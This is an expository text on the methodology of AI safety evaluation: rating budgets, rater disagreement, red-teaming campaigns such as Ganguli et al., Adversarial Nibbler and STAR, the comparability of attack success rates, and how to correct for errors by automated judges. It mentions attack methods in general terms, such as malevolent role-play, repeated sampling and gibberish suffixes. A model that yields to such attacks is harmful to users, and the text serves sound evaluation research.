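A parameter called epsilon sets how much worse B is. In the version by Pandita and colleagues, B's chance of giving each answer is a weighted average of the pool's chance and random noise, and epsilon is the weight on the noise. Suppose the pool calls an item unsafe 80% of the time, the noise for that item is 30%, and epsilon is 0.2. Model B then calls the item unsafe 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of the time.

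### From 200 ratings to 100,000

Homan and colleagues fitted their simulator to seven datasets, most of them about offensive or abusive language, and compared the models on three metrics. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the pool's. *Wins* is the number of items on which model A comes closer to the pool than model B does. The third metric compares the full distributions of ratings.

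To make B worse, they shifted its average rating of each item by a random amount up to epsilon. For five of the datasets, the table shows the smallest number of ratings, N × K, needed to detect the difference using mean absolute error.

| Dataset | Epsilon 0.05 | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Hate speech in comments | 20,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
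| Abuse of chatbots | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Offensive tweets | 100,000 | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| Hate speech about Brexit | Not detected | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Halving the difference between the models usually multiplied the number of ratings needed by four or more. The best number of ratings per item (K) was 50 or 100 in almost every case. Homan and colleagues conclude that adding items helps more than adding ratings per item for Wins, unlike for mean absolute error. But their tables don't support this for small differences between models, where 100 ratings per item was nearly always best for Wins too.

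*Forest vs Tree* is more encouraging. Pandita and colleagues tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item (K). For each of their five sets of labels, at least one metric distinguished the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, almost always with more than ten ratings per item. Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, therefore suggest that around 1,000 ratings can be enough if evaluators divide them well.

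The table gives their results for two of their four metrics, with epsilon set to 0.3. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the majority of a model's K ratings matches the majority of the pool's. *Total variation* compares the percentage of ratings each answer received, so it distinguishes a 60% to 40% split from a 90% to 10% split. D3code is a collection of possibly offensive texts rated by people in 21 countries. The two Jobs rows come from different questions about the same tweets.

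| Dataset | Ratings needed for accuracy | Best K | Ratings needed for total variation | Best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, other question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The metric matters so much because a majority vote hides model B's kind of fault. On the item that the pool and model A call unsafe 80% of the time and model B 70%, a single rating from A matches one from the pool 68% of the time and a single rating from B 62%, a gap of six points. With 25 ratings each, all three majorities are nearly always "unsafe", so A matches the pool 99.9% of the time and B 98.2%, a gap of less than two points. Extra ratings per item therefore make B harder to distinguish from A when the metric is accuracy, but they make the difference between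 70% and 80% easier to see when it is total variation.

A best K of 1 means that one rating on each of many items is enough to show which model agrees more often with a randomly chosen person, though a single rating may not be a reliable label for its item.

The 1,000-rating figure applies only to a fairly bad model B, with 30% noise, and to the metric that suits each dataset best. The best K in the table is the one that gives the lowest p-value, which is not the same as the most precise estimate. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval for total variation instead, the best K was between 1 and 8 in all five datasets.

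A more serious problem is that some of these designs contain very few items. Five hundred ratings at 80 per item cover only six conversations, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. Such small tests work in the simulation because model B has the same kind of fault everywhere, so almost any item can reveal it. A real model might handle violence well but give dangerous advice about eating disorders, and a test of six conversations would probably miss that, however many people rated them.

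No one has checked the recommendations by collecting new ratings, which Pandita and colleagues say would have cost more than their lab could afford. The results are also about models that imitate raters. An evaluator who compares two chatbots' violation rates has no reference pool to imitate, only people's ratings of each chatbot's answers. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt the simulation to that case, but their published results do not cover it.

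### Following the same rater from item to item

Both simulations treat each rating as if it came from a new person, so they leave out each rater's tendency to be similarly strict across items. This tendency caused most of the error in the example with five raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, by some of the same researchers, includes this effect.

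The 2026 study draws from people's actual ratings instead of fitted distributions. In DICES, every rater judged all 350 conversations, so the study draws a set of conversations and a set of raters, and uses the same raters for every conversation drawn. In the toxicity data, comments came in batches of 20 and the same five people rated every comment in a batch, so the study draws batches, then comments and raters within each batch. For comparison, it also runs a version that draws new raters for every item.

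The table shows the ratings needed to detect a difference when model B has 30% of its ratings altered at random.

| Dataset | Metric | New raters for every item | Same raters across items | Best K with the same raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Toxic comments | Mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 20 |
| DICES | Accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 40 |
| DICES | Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

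On the toxicity data, keeping track of raters multiplied the number of ratings needed for accuracy by five. The number needed on DICES looks unchanged partly because the study tried only a few sizes, but the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045, close to the limit. With 20% of B's ratings altered, 25,000 ratings were enough for accuracy on DICES when every item had new raters, but 50,000 were not enough when the same raters were used across items.

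For accuracy, the best number of raters per item (K) was 1 on the toxicity data and 40 on DICES. The difference may arise because the toxicity data contain only five ratings per comment. The study draws raters with replacement, so a simulated panel of 40 counts the same five people about eight times each. This adds hardly any new opinions, which makes a large K look like a waste of money. When the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity. The subject could also matter, since adversarial conversations may divide people differently from online comments.

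The best K also depends on the simulator. *Forest vs Tree* also tested accuracy on DICES and found a best K of 1, with 1,000 ratings. The newer study found a best K of 40, with 5,000 ratings, even in the version that ignores who the raters are. The two studies use different methods to create the ratings and to make model B worse. An evaluator who uses the best K from either paper is therefore also relying on that paper's simulation methods.

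### When more items are better

Riley and colleagues asked the same question about translation and reached the opposite conclusion. They had three ratings of every translation of 181 documents, which 15 systems had translated from English to German and 13 from English to Chinese. From these ratings they simulated studies with one rating per translation, and studies with two ratings per translation but half as many documents. The studies with one rating consistently gave more stable rankings of the systems, so Riley and colleagues recommend rating each item once and including more items.

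One reason for the difference is that Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores and did not try to reproduce the spread of opinion about each translation. An average over many items can be precise even if each item has only one rating. Their raters were also professionals who marked specific errors according to a shared scheme, and each rater judged all the systems' versions of a document, which cancelled out much of the effect of a rater's strictness on the ranking. The documents still varied, and only more documents could reduce the error from that variation.

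Seven raters shared the German translations and six shared the Chinese ones, with one rating per translation. Under the invented variances, 35 people rating 50 items each could cover 350 items five times, with a standard error of 3.0 points, or 1,750 items once, with a standard error of 2.6 points. When the numbers of raters and ratings are fixed, more items always make the average more precise. More ratings per item looked better in the earlier example only because that design used more raters.

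The translation study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test numbers close to ten. It also examined the ranking of systems, not the level of their scores. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not apply to raters without training or to tasks with other sources of variation. Even within their study, dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for the German language pair, while concentrating it on fewer raters did so for the Chinese pair.

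The right number of ratings per item, K, therefore depends on the purpose of the ratings. To estimate an average violation rate, evaluators should recruit many people and spread them over many prompts, with few ratings of each. But a single rating per item cannot show how much people disagree about that item. Evaluators who want to publish a trustworthy label for each item, or to test whether an automated judge reproduces the spread of human opinion, need many more ratings per item and will have to use fewer items.

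### Consensus with fewer raters

In a NeurIPS 2023 talk, Lora Aroyo, the lead author of the DICES paper, reported that the votes for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal in around 20% of the 350 conversations when all 123 raters took part. The share without clear consensus grew as the number of raters fell, according to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024).

| Raters per conversation | Conversations without clear consensus |
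|---|---|
| 123 | About 20% |
| 20 to 50 | 35% to 23% |
| Fewer than 20 | About 40% or more |

The extra close votes with fewer raters came from chance in small samples, not from the conversations becoming more controversial. Suppose that 70% of a large pool would call an answer unsafe, and that "no clear consensus" means a share between 40% and 60%. A panel of 123 would land in that range less than 1% of the time, but a panel of ten would do so about 34% of the time. A panel of ten can also make the reverse mistake, showing a clear majority about 34% of the time when the pool is split exactly in half.

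AIhub's summary does not define "very similar", so another researcher could not reproduce the exact percentages from it. The general pattern is still what sampling would produce, and it means that evaluators need large panels to identify contested items. For an item that splits the pool in half, the margin of error for the share of "unsafe" votes is about 20 percentage points with 25 raters and 10 points with about 96.

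An evaluator who wants a precise average and some information about disagreement can divide the budget. With 1,750 ratings, the evaluator could collect one rating on each of 1,000 items from a large pool of raters, and have 50 people all rate the same 15 additional items, chosen at random. The second set of ratings would show whether the pool is seriously divided on any of the 15 items, but 15 is too few to estimate how common such items are.

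## People as red teamers: who writes the attacks

Before anyone can judge a harmful answer, somebody has to provoke it. A red-teaming campaign therefore samples people twice, once to attack the system and once to judge the results, and its attack success rate depends on both samples. Leaving aside harmless answers that judges wrongly count as harmful,

attack success rate = share of attacks that use a workable approach × share of those that draw a harmful answer × share of harmful answers that judges recognise

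The table shows three invented campaigns with the same result.

| Campaign | Workable attacks | Workable attacks that draw a harmful answer | Harmful answers that judges recognise | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 80% | 10% | 75% | 6% |
| Weak attackers | 10% | 80% | 75% | 6% |
| Judges who rarely object | 80% | 50% | 15% | 6% |

A customer who saw only the 6% could not tell which model was safe.

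### What attackers try

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large campaign in which 324 crowd workers in the United States wrote 38,961 attacks on language models built by the AI company Anthropic. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were also much better than others at drawing out harmful answers.

Pay affected what the workers tried. Most came from MTurk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one target after another, which adds many attacks to a dataset but explores only one weakness.

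The instructions were deliberately open to encourage creativity, and workers chose their own topics. Nobody asked the models to write harmful software, although the models were trained partly on computer code. Anthropic's staff also found informally that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a method that does not appear in the released data. A model could therefore have done well against all 38,961 attacks and still have failed against this method.

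Some attacks also required knowledge that the workers may not have had. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether a worker without a background in chemistry could tell if a model's instructions for making a drug would work. Such a worker might report a success when the model had only produced convincing nonsense.

### Early disagreement over success

An attacker's view of whether an attack worked is itself a rating. Xu, Ju and colleagues built an earlier collection of attacks on chatbots in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (2021). The first version of their study, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), describes how crowd workers talked to a chatbot, tried to provoke it and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the workers also guessed what share of the population would object.

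Three other people then checked the labels, and the researchers chose test examples on which several checkers agreed. The researchers acknowledge that this can leave out replies that offend mainly a minority. All their raters were English speakers in the United States. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists the collection of 5,784 conversations among the datasets of a research competition.

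Ganguli and colleagues describe agreement in that earlier work as low, and they also found low agreement in their own. Their attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4 at the end of each conversation. Three reviewers then rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks in the same way. The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Who rated the attack | Rating used | Fleiss' kappa |
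|---|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.55 |

Agreement rose when the attacker was left out, so attackers rated their own results somewhat differently from the reviewers. Four raters form six pairs, and half of them include the attacker, so if chance agreement was about the same for all pairs, kappa between attackers and reviewers was about 0.43. The figures do not show whether attackers claimed too many successes or too few.

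The choice of judge also changed what the study found about the models. By the attackers' ratings, larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones. But Ganguli and colleagues also scored the conversations with an automated judge, trained on attackers' choices of the more harmful of two answers. By its scores, models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew. This was partly by design, because the training had rewarded these models for good scores from the same judge.

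Judges who share written criteria may agree more. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method in which software generates the attacks, four of its authors judged 100 answers using the same list of harms. They agreed 83% of the time and on average counted 70% of the attacks as successful. At that success rate, chance alone would produce about 58% agreement, so chance-corrected agreement is about 0.6. However, these judges were not typical, because they had developed the method together. Two automated judges rated the same answers, giving success rates of 66% and 77%.

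### Adversarial Nibbler

Adversarial Nibbler, the public challenge whose images DIVE later re-rated, shows how far attackers and policy raters can differ. In the first round (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Nibbler*), participants typed a prompt that sounded harmless and received up to 12 images from five models. If they found an image harmful, they could submit it and say what kind of harm it showed. Five raters, from a group of 14 professionals with safety training, then judged each submission.

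The challenge was open to anyone, but few people supplied most of the data. Of the 214 who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted something, and one of them sent in 566 of the 1,518 pairs of prompts and images, or about 37%. The effective number of contributors is

1 ÷ (sum of each person's squared share)

Even if the other 87 people had contributed equally, an average over the dataset could depend on who happened to take part as much as if only about seven people had each submitted the same number of images. Quaye and colleagues reduced this problem in their analysis by using only a random sample of 147 of the prolific participant's submissions.

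Participants' backgrounds affected which weaknesses they found. Some exploited religious taboos or phrases with a hidden meaning in one culture. Someone who did not know the taboo could hardly have thought of the prompt, and could easily have rated the image as safe. Website statistics suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

Every submitter considered the chosen image unsafe, but at least three of the five raters called it safe in about 29% of cases. The challenge also asked for prompts that looked harmless, and raters often thought the prompt was unsafe too. They labeled the prompt "safe" and the image "unsafe" in about 31% of submissions. The success rate is therefore 100% if submitters judge the images, about 71% if raters judge them, and about 31% if raters must also consider the prompt safe.

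Attackers and raters differed far more about some harms than others.

| Type of harm | Images marked by the submitter | Marked by at least one rater | Marked by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Submitters reported stereotypes in 407 images, while a majority of raters did so in only three. These are totals, so the three images may not be among the 407. Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds and experiences explain the difference. The raters were probably less varied than the submitters, and a majority vote would remove any stereotype that only one or two raters recognised.

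Raters also seem to have read some questions differently from submitters. Submitters said that an image targeted people's body type in 86 cases, while at least three raters said so in 1,351, nearly nine out of ten images. The paper treats such gaps as evidence that views of safety are relative. But it seems unlikely that trained raters saw an attack on body type in almost every image. They may have marked any visible personal characteristic, in which case clearer instructions would have removed much of the disagreement.

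The scoring could also have influenced what people submitted. Participants earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, and a bonus for variety. Anyone trying to move up the leaderboard had a reason to look for nudity rather than stereotypes, which raters seldom confirmed. If so, a small number of submissions about bias would be weak evidence of how often the models produced biased images.

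### How STAR directs attackers

Open instructions let attackers drift towards familiar topics. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to prevent this by giving each attacker a different assignment, which software assembled from up to five parameters:

1. a rule from the safety policy that the attacker should get the chatbot to break
2. how hard to push, from low to high
3. a use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
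4. a topic, which the attacker chooses before starting
5. for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

The flatmate's question about stolen food could have come from such an assignment. It would specify a rule against helping with physical harm, low pressure, a user looking for advice, and cooking as the topic.

In January 2024, the team collected 8,360 English conversations with an unnamed company's chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. All participants lived in the United States. The paper gives the number of red teamers as 227 in one place and 286 in another.

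The assignments spread attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups, except for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, because the team could not recruit enough of them. This let the team compare combinations of race and gender. Neither trait alone made a significant difference to how often the chatbot broke the rules, but adding their combinations to the statistical model improved its fit. The chatbot produced more hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of women of colour, which a campaign that recorded only race or only gender could have missed.

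Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from STAR with those from three other sources: the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023, and ordinary conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of the four sources, placed them on one map with similar conversations close together, and divided the map into 20 clusters.

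| Source | Largest clusters | Share in the three largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias, racism, medical topics | 56% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Help with malicious acts, sexual or creative writing, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON contest | Refusals and AI training, personal data, passwords | 43% |
| Conversations flagged by users | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% |

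The paper concludes from looking at the map that STAR covered the risks about as broadly as the others, despite its narrower instructions. The shares in the last column, calculated from the paper's cluster counts, show that STAR was slightly more concentrated than the other two campaigns. This fits its purpose, which was to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes. The evidence therefore supports STAR as a way to steer attackers rather than to cover more risks.

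The comparison also can't show what effect the instructions had, because different people attacked different models in the three campaigns, and DEF CON participants had only three days. A fairer test would randomly give half of a group of attackers STAR's assignments and the other half open instructions, and have them all attack the same chatbot.

The map also shows that all three campaigns rarely covered software and image analysis. The cluster on those topics contains 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations but only 12 of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations. Many of those 426 may have been ordinary malfunctions rather than safety failures. But STAR did not let attackers upload files, so they could not have found a failure that depended on one.

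### Matching people to the group under attack

STAR also chose raters to suit the topic. Medical professionals rated conversations about health, fact-checkers rated those about public affairs, and the team tried to match raters of hate speech and stereotypes to the targeted group. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of a group know the insults directed at them and have the strongest claim to judge those insults.

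Matched raters flagged 45% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For unmatched raters, the paper reports 30% in its text and 39% in its table. Neither figure fits the results for the two separate rules, because unmatched raters flagged 41% of the conversations under each, which makes 41% overall. The gap is therefore probably closer to four percentage points than 15. The paper reports the overall difference as statistically significant, but in separate tests of each rule, only the difference for hate speech, 50% against 41%, was significant.

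Matched raters judged 62% of these conversations and unmatched raters 38%, so the two groups may also have seen different material. Having both groups rate the same conversations would settle this. Their written reasons do suggest a real difference in what they noticed. Matched raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, such as praise that reduces a group to one talent. Unmatched raters more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice, and they gave more credit for disclaimers.

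Matching attackers to the group they targeted made no clear difference. The team assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What an arbitrator adds

Two raters judged each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely did not", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating with reasons. The arbitrator met the same matching requirements as the first two raters, and the dataset keeps all three ratings.

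When two ratings are that far apart, one rater thinks the chatbot broke the rule and the other thinks it did not. Raters who chose "probably broke" and "probably did not" also disagree about the verdict, but their conversation did not go to an arbitrator. The procedure therefore skips cases where both raters were unsure, which might have benefited most from another review.

Weidinger and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of just picking a side. Many disputes were about what the rule meant, such as whether a story containing a stereotype promotes it, or whether a chatbot is at fault if the attacker tricked it. An evaluator could use such explanations to improve the policy.

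It is less clear that arbitration makes the verdict more reliable. Suppose 60% of suitable raters would say the chatbot broke the rule, and reading the explanations changes nobody's mind. Two arbitrators chosen at random would then disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so arbitration would replace the disagreement with one more person's opinion. If the explanations do help people reach the same conclusion, arbitrators should disagree less often.

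The paper does not report such a test. Evaluators could run one by sending the same disputed conversations to several arbitrators and showing the raters' explanations to only half of them. They could also show the first two raters each other's explanations and ask whether they want to change their ratings. STAR's raters never learned what the arbitrator decided.

Agreement among STAR's raters was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when the scale was reduced to two answers. Weidinger and colleagues consider this comparable to earlier campaigns. The similar numbers do not show that the raters were equally consistent, because agreement depends on the mix of items. But they are also no evidence that matching and written reasons brought people much closer together.

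### When success rates can be compared

Developers and researchers often treat a lower attack success rate as proof of a safer model. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is often unjustified. Their argument has four premises:

1. An attack success rate is an estimate. Testers try a limited number of goals, such as getting help with fraud, but want to know how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed in general.
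2. Comparing two estimates is meaningful only if they refer to the same kind of quantity, with comparable goals, resources and rules for counting a success.
3. The prompts and judges must also measure that quantity accurately enough that errors do not favour one side.
4. Published comparisons often fail to meet these conditions.

It follows that a difference between two published rates is often poor evidence about which system is safer or which attack is stronger.

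The first premise holds whenever testers draw a conclusion beyond the attacks they tried. To support the second, Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 answers per goal with its own method and chose the most promising one, but generated only one per goal with the rival. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

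They also showed that repetition alone can be an effective attack. They sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods on this model. The studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the specialised method may have added little beyond repetition.

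The third premise concerns errors in prompts and judging. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test and checked them against the policy they were meant to violate. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answered the harmless ones would have looked less safe.

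Judges' errors can make equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. In an example from the paper, two systems each give a harmful answer to half of the attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time about both, yet the reported rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. This could happen if the second system tends to begin with an alarming phrase and then refuse.

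The fourth premise is about how researchers work in practice, and Chouldechova and colleagues support it with well-known examples instead of a count. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 give no definition of harm and only five develop their own. Wan and colleagues also had eight automated judges assess the same 1,040 answers, and the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge's ratings showed the first of two models to be more than twice as vulnerable as the second, while another's showed the reverse and a human rater's showed little difference.

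Two campaigns can test the same model with equally skilled attackers and still get very different results. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a borderline answer, which 40% of raters would call unsafe, and that all other answers are plainly harmless. A new panel of three raters judges each answer. One campaign makes a single attempt per goal and uses the panel's majority vote. The other makes ten attempts per goal and counts the goal as achieved if any rater objects to any answer.

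| Attempts per goal | Majority of three raters must object | One objection is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 30% | 56% |

The first campaign would report 3.5% and the second 56%. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A company worried about a casual user might care about a single attempt, while one worried about a determined attacker should allow for many.

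Comparisons within a campaign can still be useful. Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned attackers to models without telling them which one they were attacking, so differences in skill should roughly balance out. A very large difference can also persist when the judge changes. All eight judges in the study by Wan and colleagues rated one attack method far above the other, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. If the purpose of a campaign is to find failures for developers to fix, one convincing example is useful whatever the overall rate.

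Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define success ambiguously, and that other researchers can rarely correct the success rates without detailed records. A reader who had every attempt and rating from the ten-attempt campaign could calculate all four figures in the table.

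## Automated judges built on human ratings

Few red-teaming campaigns have a human rating for every attempt, because an automated judge usually rates most of the answers. To build the judge, evaluators either train a classifier on answers that people have labelled, or give a general-purpose language model the safety policy and ask it to judge each answer. Either way, they should test the judge on labelled answers that they did not use to build it. Evaluators usually collect several ratings of each test answer, merge them into one reference label and measure how often the judge matches it, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

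### What 90% agreement can mean

An automated judge that agrees with human labels 90% of the time could be perfect or useless, depending on the test answers and the labels. If 10% of the answers are harmful and the labels are accurate, a judge that calls every answer safe will match 90% of the labels. If the labels come from one rater who is wrong about one answer in ten, a judge that is always right will also match 90% of them.

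To interpret the figure, evaluators need to know how often people agree with each other. Two raters who each make independent mistakes on one answer in ten agree 82% of the time, so a judge that agrees with one of them 90% of the time matches that rater more often than a second person would. But if nine in ten answers are actually safe, software that labels every answer "safe" would also agree with such a rater 82% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, would be about 0.

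*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether language models hold their position or give in under attack, compares its automated judge with human raters. On 30 answers, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to unclear borderline cases rather than a systematic fault in the judge. That is plausible, but a kappa from 30 answers has a margin of error of roughly 0.3. A judge can also agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still make a systematic mistake that they don't.

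A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on whose labels the evaluators use. In the smaller DICES collection, company experts and the crowd majority disagreed on 34% of the conversations. A judge that matched the crowd majority on every conversation would therefore agree with the experts on 66% of them.

### How judge errors change a violation rate

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless answers it passes. Together they determine the violation rate that evaluators observe:

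observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The table shows the results for a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 5.00% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 4.95% | 5.85% |
| 5% | 4.50% | 4.75% | 9.25% |
| 20% | 18.00% | 4.00% | 22% |
| 50% | 45.00% | 2.50% | 47.5% |

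When the true violation rate is 5%, the judge labels about 94.75% of answers correctly, but the rate it reports is nearly double the true one, and more than half of the answers it flags are harmless. These errors also make systems look more alike. A system with a true rate of 5% produces five times as many harmful answers as one with a true rate of 1%, but its reported rate is only 1.6 times as high.

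False alarms matter most for very safe systems. This judge would still flag 5% of the answers from a system that never gave a harmful one. To confirm that a system gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time, evaluators would need either a judge that wrongly flags far fewer than one in a thousand harmless answers or a way to correct for the judge's errors.

### Correcting the rate

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

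true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (9.25% − 5%) ÷ 85% = 5%. This correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, was proposed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers with both a human label and the judge's verdict. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the judge flags harmful answers at a higher rate than harmless ones.

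The corrected rate is only as precise as the estimated error rates. With 200 harmless answers in the calibration set, the estimate of specificity could easily fall anywhere from 92% to 98%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 1.5% to 8.2%. Human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers would give about the same margin of error without the judge, so thousands of the judge's verdicts would add almost no precision.

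A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the rate that people found and adjusts it with the judge's verdicts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate for all answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose that people call 6% of 200 sampled answers unsafe, and that the judge flags 10% of the sample but only 9.25% of all answers. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of unsafe answers than the full set, so the estimate should be below 6%. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. Here the best value is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 5.6%, about as precise as an estimate from 340 human labels without a judge. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays near 6%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that PPI++ gives more precise estimates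 than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### Judges that treat models differently

Both corrections can go wrong if evaluators measure the judge's errors on one model and apply them to another. Suppose models A and B both have a true violation rate of 5%, but the judge's specificity is 95% for A and only 90% for B. The observed rates are 9.25% and 14%. If evaluators correct both with A's error rates, they get 5% for A and 10.6% for B, which widens the gap from 4.75 to 5.6 percentage points even though the true rates are equal.

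A judge might make more mistakes about one model than another for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a study in which observed attack success rates fell as the target model's answers got longer, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length. Some attacks append gibberish to a request, which may draw nonsensical answers that common judges can mistake for successful attacks. Yet jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model.

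*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Fiedler had a language model, Mistral Large, judge whether two smaller models had answered exam questions correctly. The questions have known answers, so he could check the results. The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy between the two smaller models, in percentage points.

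| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge was much less accurate on the better model. Its uncorrected verdicts put the worse model ahead, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models nearly tripled that gap. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. The PPI++ estimate put the better model ahead but overstated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

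Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model. A low J makes any correction unstable, and a difference in J between models is a reason not to use shared error rates. Shared error rates can also mislead when no such difference is detected. In mathematics, J did not differ significantly between the models, but the correction with shared error rates still found a significant difference where there was practically none. The study did not concern safety, where evaluators would usually have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

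### Corrections that reproduce the raters' mistakes

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Suppose that a judge is perfect, but the raters who label the calibration set mistakenly call 5% of harmless answers unsafe. If 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the raters label about 97 unsafe, while the judge flags the correct 50. The judge then appears to miss almost half of the unsafe answers, and the correction raises the estimated share of unsafe answers from the true 5% to about 9.75%, the same share the raters would have reported.

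A correction therefore estimates what a particular group of raters would have found if they had judged every answer. For the smaller DICES collection, that figure would be 24% with labels from the crowd majority and 50% with labels from the experts. More calibration data would make either estimate more precise but would not help an evaluator choose between them.

Rastogi and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared three existing ways of judging the 1,000 images in DIVE. The policy raters' majority vote called 24% of the images unsafe. Two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, flagged 34% and 25%. All three agreed on only 9% of the images as unsafe. That is more than the 2% expected if they had flagged images independently, but the policy raters and ShieldGemma evidently differed on which images were unsafe, even though they flagged nearly the same number.

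| Type of harm | Images | All three said "safe" | All three said "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violence | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

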